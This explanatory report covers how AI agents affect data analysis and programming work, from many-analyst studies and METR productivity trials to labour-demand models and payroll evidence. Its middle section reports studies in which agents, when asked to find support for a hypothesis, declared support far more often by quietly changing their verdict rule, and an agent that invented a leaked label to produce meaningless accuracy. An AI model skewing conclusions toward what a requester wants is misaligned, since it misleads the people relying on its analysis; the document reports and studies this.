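Even a good prediction doesn't answer the director's question of why customers leave. Suppose the call centre offers discounts only to people who ring up to cancel, who were already more likely to leave. If 300 of the 1,000 customers who received a discount last year left, and 900 of the other 9,000 did, discounts would seem to triple the risk of leaving, from 10 per cent to 30. To measure the discount's real effect, the company could offer it to a random half of the next 1,000 people who ring up to cancel. If 150 of the 500 with the offer leave, and 250 of the 500 without it, the discount prevented 100 departures.

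An agent can explain this problem when asked and write the analysis of the experiment in minutes. But it can't correct for the call centre's habit if the habit isn't recorded anywhere it can read, and somebody has to persuade the call centre to run the experiment. A held-out test won't reveal the mistake either, because a model that uses a discount as a warning sign predicts departures well whether the discount drives customers away or keeps them.

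Analysts often can't run an experiment and have to use existing records. They choose which customers to include, which differences to adjust for and what kind of model to fit. Different reasonable choices can lead to opposite answers.

### The same data, different conclusions

Researchers gave 29 teams of human analysts the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on the football data and two other datasets. In nearly 5,000 runs of four models, each agent cleaned the data, chose its method and wrote a conclusion alone. A separate model rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining runs still reached different conclusions, and on one dataset they differed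 on the direction of the effect.

Agents don't seem to vary more than people do. On the football question, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the human analyses and 86 per cent of the agents' analyses answered yes. Some of the choices that matter are too small for anyone to list in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) found that about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from the runs by Bertran and colleagues were not on their checklist, and that one of these decisions changed a conclusion.

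More worryingly, a request can easily push an agent towards an answer. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for a specification that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditing model narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

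In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 73 human teams that had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy, running Claude Code and Codex twenty times each. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs declaring support rose from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, while its estimates hardly changed. It had dropped the rule for reaching a verdict from the estimates, so checking the estimates alone would not have revealed the problem.

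A broadband director who already blames prices could likewise get an analysis that agrees by asking an agent for proof that prices are driving customers away. Human analysts might do the same, but the evidence is mixed. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which analysts' prior beliefs had little to do with their results, while Alizadeh and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the immigration data that did find a connection. Repeating the request until the answer suits is much cheaper with an agent. A data scientist could also use an agent honestly, by having it run the analysis fifty times with different reasonable choices and showing the director the full range of results, which few companies could have afforded with human analysts.

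This variation makes open-ended analysis hard to score. If 29 competent teams can't agree, graders have no answer key and can only judge whether each step is defensible. *DAComp*, a benchmark that includes open-ended business problems, uses an LLM as its judge, which may miss the same things the agent missed.

### Advising on a decision

Business-school cases come closest to testing the final step. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares models' answers with instructors' solutions. The models did well overall, but even the leading ones met every criterion on fewer than half the questions. Missing points are harder to notice than wrong ones, because the reader has to know what should have been there.

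A case also gives the model the relevant facts. In a real firm, the model may not know that the broadband director has promised the board not to cut prices, or that one district's cables are failing. A recommendation that ignores both facts could be well argued and still be useless. An agent could use these facts if someone told it, so the problem is partly a lack of access and may shrink as firms connect agents to more of their records.

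### Managers who query the data themselves

Many requests to analysts are much simpler than this project. Husain (2026), in *Evals for Data Agents*, says a data agent can now answer a question like "which cohort had the highest churn?" (which group of customers left at the highest rate), which would normally go to a data analyst. Software companies sell tools for this. Pourreza and Kubik (2025), in *A new top score*, say Google's query-writing models can be used to let non-technical staff get their own data. Ma and colleagues report that Uber's internal tool handles over 1.2 million queries a month and that thousands of OpenAI's employees use an agent that covers 70,000 datasets.

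The director at the broadband company could ask an AI model for last month's cancellations by town and have them in a minute, without waiting for the data scientist. The data scientist would then no longer have to handle short, well-defined requests like this one. It is hard to say how much work this saves on average without good figures on how analysts spend their time. It could be most of the job for an analyst who mainly pulls numbers and updates reports, while for the data scientist in the example it might be a morning a week. Usage figures don't measure the work saved either, since some of Uber's 1.2 million queries must be questions that nobody would have asked an analyst.

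Self-service also creates some work. If the sales manager's agent counts customers who moved house as lost and the finance manager's doesn't, the two managers will get different loss rates, and someone has to find out why. The results from SynthCorp suggest that writing down one shared definition would prevent many such disagreements, because a single document improved the agents' answers so much. An analyst is well placed to write it, but a small company needs only one person for this, and agents can help draft it.

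## Do AI tools make individual practitioners faster?

Researchers who have compared work with and without AI have found everything from a 19 per cent slowdown to large gains. The results depend heavily on which tools people used, how well they already knew the code and what the researchers counted as output. A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how much time it saves a person who uses it for part of the day and has to explain the task, wait for an answer and check it.

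### METR's trial of early 2025

The slowdown comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks from a project they regularly worked on, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

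Because the developers fixed the list in advance, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for difficulty, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off. On average, the 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

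Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort. That may be why it felt faster, though the trial didn't establish this.

These developers were also unusually hard to help. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. A developer who already knows which file contains a fault gains little from an assistant that has to search for it. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising and said their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

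### The repeat, and why METR distrusts it

The models and tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 per cent figure reflects older technology. In August 2025 METR began repeating the study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

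METR considers both figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25 per cent. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will measure no gain.

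Other problems made the figures harder to interpret. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from accepting tasks without AI. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

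### Why speed and value differ

Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, using three different wordings, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

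Even the lower numbers are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among the 16 developers in its trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about gains reported from memory.

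The gap between speed and value has a different cause, which METR explains with an example. A software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

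With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33 per cent gain in speed. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a 50 per cent gain. The gain in value should be between the two. For example, if the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41 per cent.

The gap widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's three figures are 67 per cent for the old tasks, 124 per cent for value and 200 per cent for the new tasks. Someone who asks "how long would today's work have taken me without AI?" is measuring the new tasks. These include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a data scientist might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would once have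 taken a week but that nobody needed very much.

Estimates of the time AI saves can include work that people wouldn't have done without it. METR analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026, and used an LLM to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. But one staff member said they wouldn't have done three and a half of eight past pieces of work without AI, and these made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time that person's work would have taken without it.

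### What the Codex repository shows

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers presumably know how to use it as well as anyone. Three LLMs read each pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce it alone and without AI. Epoch added up these estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8 per cent of these days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

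That 2 per cent is about two days out of only 101 working days. The share was 0.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1 per cent in the fourth, which suggests that almost all of the rise came in 2026. Even then, about three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work.

Epoch describes its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The estimates are also rough, since on the median pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Still, the growth in the share of very productive days is hard to explain unless AI made these engineers faster.

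### Company developers, novices and experts

Laboratory experiments have tended to show larger gains from AI than studies of real work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's results normally vary) in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory gain differed reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and need little knowledge of existing code.

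The largest randomised evidence from companies predates coding agents. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Many of them didn't use it, so simply comparing developers with and without early access would understate its effect on those who used it. Dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share who used Copilot corrects for this. If 40 per cent of the group with early access use it, nobody in the other group does, and the first group completes 10 per cent more work, the gain per user is 10/0.4, or 25 per cent.

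GitHub Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by an estimated 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the likely range is roughly 6 to 46 per cent. Recent hires and junior developers seemed to gain more, although the evidence on seniority came only from Microsoft. Two of the study's six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Two studies cover newer tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, coding agents that developers run by typing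 commands.

| Study | Tools | Rise in pull requests | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion, 2022–23 | 26% | Recent hires and juniors |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | About 46% | Managers; engineers' gains similar at all levels |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Coding agents, January to April 2026 | 24% | Juniors and senior managers |

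Neither of the newer studies assigned the tools at random. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. Output rose 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones, which fits METR's early result from large, mature projects.

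The evidence is mixed on whether AI closes the gap between novices and experts. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers worldwide adopt AI more, but He and colleagues cite the published version of that research as finding that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Some of the Microsoft engineers surveyed for Murphy-Hill and colleagues also thought agents suited senior people better, because they can break up a task and recognise bad output. In the same study, juniors' pull requests rose more than mid-level engineers' did. Both could be true, because a count of pull requests leaves out the time senior colleagues spend checking juniors' work.

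Comparable evidence on data analysts is scarce. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial. It gave 20 professionals with varying experience of data science a test that a large American software company had used to hire data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, with the help of an AI agent. The dataset didn't record who had left, which was stated in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent would invent a "left the company" label from some of the columns and then predict it from the same columns, so its accuracy of above 90 per cent was meaningless.

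Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this mistake, a form of the leakage that also affects agents working alone. People who delegated more got further through the task but were more likely to submit something invalid. The experts more often broke the problem up and questioned the agent's work, so they finished less. Participants who trusted the agent felt more confident, but their work was no better. The study can't show whether AI made anyone faster, because everyone used it, but it does show how a novice could appear more productive than an expert if the employer counted only finished work.

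### When review doesn't speed up

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. They reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer merged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, though He and colleagues can't say how much of the increase beyond 46 per cent was due to AI.

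Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review can limit how much a team releases. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day, and its reviewers and testers can check 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, the team can still release only 12. Its output rises by 20 per cent, and by the end of a five-day week 40 changes are waiting.

The company mostly let software do the reviewing rather than moving people from writing code to reviewing it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

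So far, this doesn't seem to have caused obvious faults at the company. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures would miss faults that take a year to appear, or code that slowly becomes harder to modify. If AI review turns out to be good enough, the bottleneck will be temporary, and some of the reviewing that senior developers now do could be automated too.

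Spending on Claude Code rose along with output, from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending is still small beside a developer's salary.

### Why a faster worker isn't necessarily a safer one

A developer who speeds up while colleagues don't will probably look more valuable to an employer. But when everyone has the same tools, everyone's output rises and the developer's standing may not change. At the company with the doubling target, someone who merged 40 per cent more pull requests had improved a lot but was still well short of the goal. Developers who refuse the tools can fare worse. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt them, according to He and colleagues.

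The employer also decides what happens to the time saved. It may ask for more software or employ fewer people, depending largely on how much more software its customers want when the price falls. In METR's survey, the median worker said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR points out that employers capture the value of employees' work.

Speed is also worth less in a part of the job that no longer delays the rest of the work. A firm whose reviewers are already behind gains little from another developer who can write code quickly, and more from one who can tell which changes are safe to release.

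Speed also doesn't protect anyone from cuts made for other reasons. The blogger jsr6720 writes in *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar* that a 2024 draft of Cui and colleagues' paper mentioned a Copilot experiment at Accenture that ended early because a large layoff had hit 42 per cent of the participants. Nothing suggests that AI caused the layoff.

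## Why could cheaper programming mean more jobs or fewer?

Whether faster programming reduces the number of jobs depends mainly on how much more software customers want once it costs less. If they want a lot more, programmers as a group can have more work than before, even though each program takes fewer hours.

### Three forces on the number of jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In their model, automation changes the demand for workers in three ways. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which removes work. The product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Finally, new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

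Suppose an agent can now write most of a booking website. The developer who used to write that code loses those hours of work. But a small hotel that could never afford a booking site can now order one, and someone has to find out how the hotel handles cancellations. The web firm may also start paying someone to supervise its agents, a job that didn't exist a few years ago.

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but nothing guarantees that enough of them will appear. Using industry data up to the late 2010s, they attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster automation, slower creation of new tasks and weaker productivity growth. New tasks may also be automated soon after they appear. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools already do much of the reviewing of AI-written code, which had looked like new work for people.

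### From productivity to employment

The first two forces fit into one formula. It follows from a model that the economist Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built to explain the history of manufacturing. Set output per practitioner before AI at 1, and let *A* be the factor by which AI raises it. With *L* practitioners, total output is *A* × *L*. If firms compete hard on price, the price falls to the cost of the labour in each unit, where *w* is the wage:

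p = w/A

The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If it stays constant, customers buy

q = k × p^(−e)

where *k* stands for the size of the market. Firms make what customers buy, so A × L = k × (w/A)^(−e), which rearranges to

L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

If the wage and the size of the market stay the same, AI multiplies employment by A^(e − 1). Employment rises if *e* is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and doesn't change if it equals 1.

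In a job where coding fills 30 per cent of the week, which is near the top of the range in the surveys of developers' time, halving coding time with AI shrinks a week's work to 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of a week. *A* is then 1/0.85, or 1.18. If coding takes no time at all, *A* is 1/0.7, or 1.43.

| Time that coding takes | A | Employment at e = 0.5 | Employment at e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 1.18 | −8% | +8% |
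| No time | 1.43 | −16% | +20% |

In the first row, 85 practitioners can now produce what 100 did before, and the price falls by 15 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 28 per cent more, and producing that much takes 108 people. At 0.5, they buy 8 per cent more, which takes 92 people. The productivity gain in this row is realistic, since most experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

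Better AI makes the elasticity matter more. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Each worker could then produce ten times as much, so *A* in the formula is 10, and everyone keeps a job only if customers buy ten times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5 about two-thirds of the jobs disappear, and at 1.5 the number of jobs more than triples.

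### What can break the formula

The assumption about prices matters most. If a software company faces little competition, it can keep the saving as profit. If it passes on only half of the 15 per cent saving, its price falls by 7.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by 12 per cent and the company needs 96 of its 100 practitioners, compared with 108 under full competition. If it passes on nothing, it needs 85. The price also falls by only 7.5 per cent if the company passes on the full saving but practitioners' pay makes up only half the price, with the rest going on sales staff, servers and the AI tools themselves. In practice, therefore, an elasticity a little above 1 is not enough to prevent job losses.

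Wages also change. If demand for practitioners rises faster than people can train, their pay goes up, so the price of software falls less and fewer new jobs appear than if pay had stayed the same. If demand falls, lower pay saves some jobs, so a count of jobs misses part of the damage to job security.

The elasticity also has to describe the whole market, because a firm that cuts its prices can grow quickly by taking customers from its rivals, which adds no jobs overall. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, gives this as one reason why effects measured inside adopting firms could differ from those on the whole market.

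Many programmers and data analysts work on their own employer's systems rather than on products for sale. For these programmers, the elasticity depends on how many more projects managers approve when each one costs less, and for the analysts, on how many more questions managers ask. A sales director who used to wait three days for a breakdown by region might ask for ten when the wait is an hour. But if the director can get all ten from a chatbot, demand for analysis grows tenfold without creating any work for the analyst.

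### Why demand fills up

Bessen studied cloth, steel and cars, and their history explains why the elasticity of demand is unlikely to stay constant. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, enough to more than triple the labour needed. Employment later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade accounts for some of the loss, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in industries like this one to technology and changing demand.

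Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity fell in all three industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some much more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, and curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once nearly everyone has clothes and curtains, a further cut adds little demand.

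The same thing could happen with software. Suppose a company has 100 possible software projects, with values that rise in even steps to $100,000. Each costs $80,000 at first, the price of a year's work by one practitioner. AI then halves the labour and cost of each project three times.

| Cost per project | Projects worth doing | Practitioners needed |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 60 | 30 |
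| $20,000 | 80 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 11 |

The first halving adds ten jobs, the second eliminates those ten, and the third eliminates nine more. Someone who looked at the company after the first halving would correctly conclude that AI had increased employment there, but that would no longer be true after the second.

The numbers in this comparison are invented, and its weakest part is the fixed list of projects. Bessen points out that AI might lead to new products, which would add projects to the list and postpone the fall. We also can't tell from the history of cloth where software is on the curve today. In the model, however, the turning point depends on the price, not on how much time has passed. Cotton's elasticity took more than a century to fall from about 2 to almost zero. If the price of software falls much faster than the price of cloth did, the rise and the fall could both happen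 within one person's career.

### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

The calculation so far has treated a job's tasks as separate, so that automating one just frees some hours. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, instead assume that the tasks depend on one another, so that failure at any one ruins the result. For example, a well-written program that solves the wrong problem is worth very little. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, which refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

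In the model, the value of the output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time a worker spends on it. Suppose a developer splits a 40-hour week equally among five tasks: finding out what users need, design, coding, testing and release. The output is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 32,768. If AI takes over coding at the same quality, the developer has ten hours for each of the other four tasks, and the output becomes 8 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 80,000, which is about 2.4 times as high. If the tasks were separate, saving a fifth of the hours would make output only 1.25 times as high.

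The machine doesn't even have to be as good as the person. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the condition. If AI takes over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises as long as the machine's quality, as a share of the worker's old quality, is above

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If coding is one of five tasks, the AI must code at least 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41, times as well as the developer used to for the final product not to get worse. An AI that codes half as well would therefore still improve the product, because the developer does the other four tasks better than before.

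These gains are probably too large for real jobs, since interviewing users for twice as long rarely teaches a developer twice as much. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the gain in the example would be 1.56 instead of 2.4. That is still more than 1.25, so the argument doesn't require quality to rise in proportion to time. It also assumes that people spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks, but an employer could fill those hours with a second project.

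Workers whose output is worth more can usually earn more, but the number of jobs still depends on demand. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs only one worker. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper technology expands an occupation when demand for its work rises sharply as the price falls and the technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

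People who expect cheaper programming to create more jobs often cite radiology. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The United States now has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists. But the shortage comes partly from an ageing population that needs more scans, so we can't tell from it how much of the demand comes from AI making radiologists more productive.

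The chain argument fails when AI can do every step. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work in the rest, while automating all of them lowers it. With no human steps left, workers can't move their freed hours to other parts of the task, and extra sales need only extra computing, so the elasticity of demand no longer affects employment. Full automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen looked at the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. But no technology in those sixty years could attempt most of the tasks in an office job.

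The last tasks in a job may also be automated quickly. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone afterwards, but if it is the worker's only remaining task, automating it saves the whole salary, so the firm has far more reason to spend the money. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost that value. In that case, a rising salary would be poor evidence of long-term security.

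*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that AI can also take over steps that people do better, because a firm may save money by leaving a whole run of neighbouring steps to AI. For example, a developer might write better tests than an agent does, but having the agent stop after coding and wait for the developer to read the code could cost the firm more than the better tests are worth. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the steps on either side. Testing, which comes straight after coding, therefore looks more vulnerable than finding out what users need.

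Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that better models alone won't automate the first and the last, so people will keep doing those tasks. If this forecast is right, the effect on employment again depends on demand for software.

### Is demand for software growing?

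People are making more software. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower: the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) reports that the App Store is on course for more than a million new apps in 2026, above the 2016 record of 890,000, but that most of the new apps look low-quality.

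This evidence is about supply, but the formula depends on what customers buy. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) gather the available evidence on demand in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They cite another study led by Demirer, which found more new applications across software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. That study also found that AI tools raised the number of code changes more than the number of finished releases. If people mostly ignore the new apps, the apps won't support many jobs.

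Total spending, which is price times quantity, would be a better test. If prices fall and spending still rises, the elasticity is probably above 1. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software had gained a larger share of US business investment and that installations of the commercial programs they tracked had grown. These increases would suggest elastic demand only if software has become cheaper to buy, and a firm's subscription may cost the same as before even if the code behind it took half the time to write. Malo and colleagues also can't separate the effect of coding agents from other reasons companies buy software.

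In a McKinsey survey of organisations, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey had 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. It doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. If the customer's own developers build the tool, the work has moved from one employer to another. But if an accountant builds it with an agent, software production has risen without creating work for programmers or data scientists. An elasticity calculated from the amount of software in use would then overstate the number of jobs.

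Job vacancies are more direct evidence, and they don't show a boom. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on openings at over 9,000 technology companies and concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Interest rates, company budgets and expectations about AI all affect vacancies, so a stall doesn't prove that the elasticity of demand is below 1. But it doesn't support the claim that cheaper programming is already creating a surge in programming jobs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the long-run response of software demand as an open empirical question, and this evidence doesn't settle it. Growth in demand probably replaces some of the lost work, but nobody yet knows if it replaces all of it.

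### Who loses when the total grows

Even if demand is elastic enough for the occupation to grow, employers may no longer need the people whose tasks AI takes over. Suppose a firm has three juniors, who spend 80 per cent of their time coding, and seven seniors, who spend about 9 per cent, so coding makes up 30 per cent of the firm's work. If AI reduces coding time to nothing and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, the firm grows by 20 per cent, as in the earlier table, from ten people to twelve.

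The firm now sells about 1.7 times as much software, so it needs 1.7 times as much non-coding work. The juniors used to do 0.6 of a person's worth of that work, and the seniors 6.4. Multiplying both by 1.7 gives about one junior and eleven seniors. The firm now employs two more people in total, but two of its three juniors have lost their jobs. It could avoid this by giving juniors some of the seniors' work, but it would have to train them first.

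Raymond and Dillon found a milder version of this at large firms. After adopting Copilot, these firms hired fewer juniors for coding-heavy jobs, while experienced hiring and total headcount held steady. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software job listings had risen by 15 per cent while employment among young developers had fallen by 20 per cent.

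The new work may also be in another city, or in a hospital's IT department instead of a software company, and Bessen warns that moving and retraining can be very disruptive even when total employment stays high. Employers may change which tasks each job includes. In Gans's example, a hospital where AI reads the scans could have one person both talk to doctors and monitor the AI, or split those tasks between two specialists. A radiologist who was mainly good at reading scans might not suit either arrangement.

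Job losses can also come before job gains. A firm can leave a post empty as soon as its team speeds up, but a hotel that might order a booking site first has to notice that prices have fallen, find the money and decide what it wants. Programmers and data scientists who lose their jobs in the meantime have to pay the rent until those orders arrive, and may then compete for the work with people who stayed employed and kept up with the tools.

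## Who has lost work so far?

People in their early twenties have lost out most so far, and many of them were never hired. American firms employ more experienced software developers than they did when ChatGPT came out, but fewer young ones, mainly because they have hired fewer beginners. Payroll records are the best evidence for this. Job advertisements and graduate unemployment figures only partly support it, and there is very little separate evidence about data scientists and analysts.

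### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses an anonymised sample of records from ADP, a payroll company that handles the pay of more than 26 million American workers. The government's monthly household survey is too small to show reliably what is happening to 23-year-olds in one occupation, but payroll records show who each firm employs every month. The sample includes only firms that appear in every month, because a firm that switched to ADP would otherwise look as if it had hired its whole staff at once.

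They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings and the middle of Eloundou and colleagues' three scores. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, computer programmers, accountants and customer service representatives. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers. They mainly compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three, starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

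| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | about 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | about 110 |

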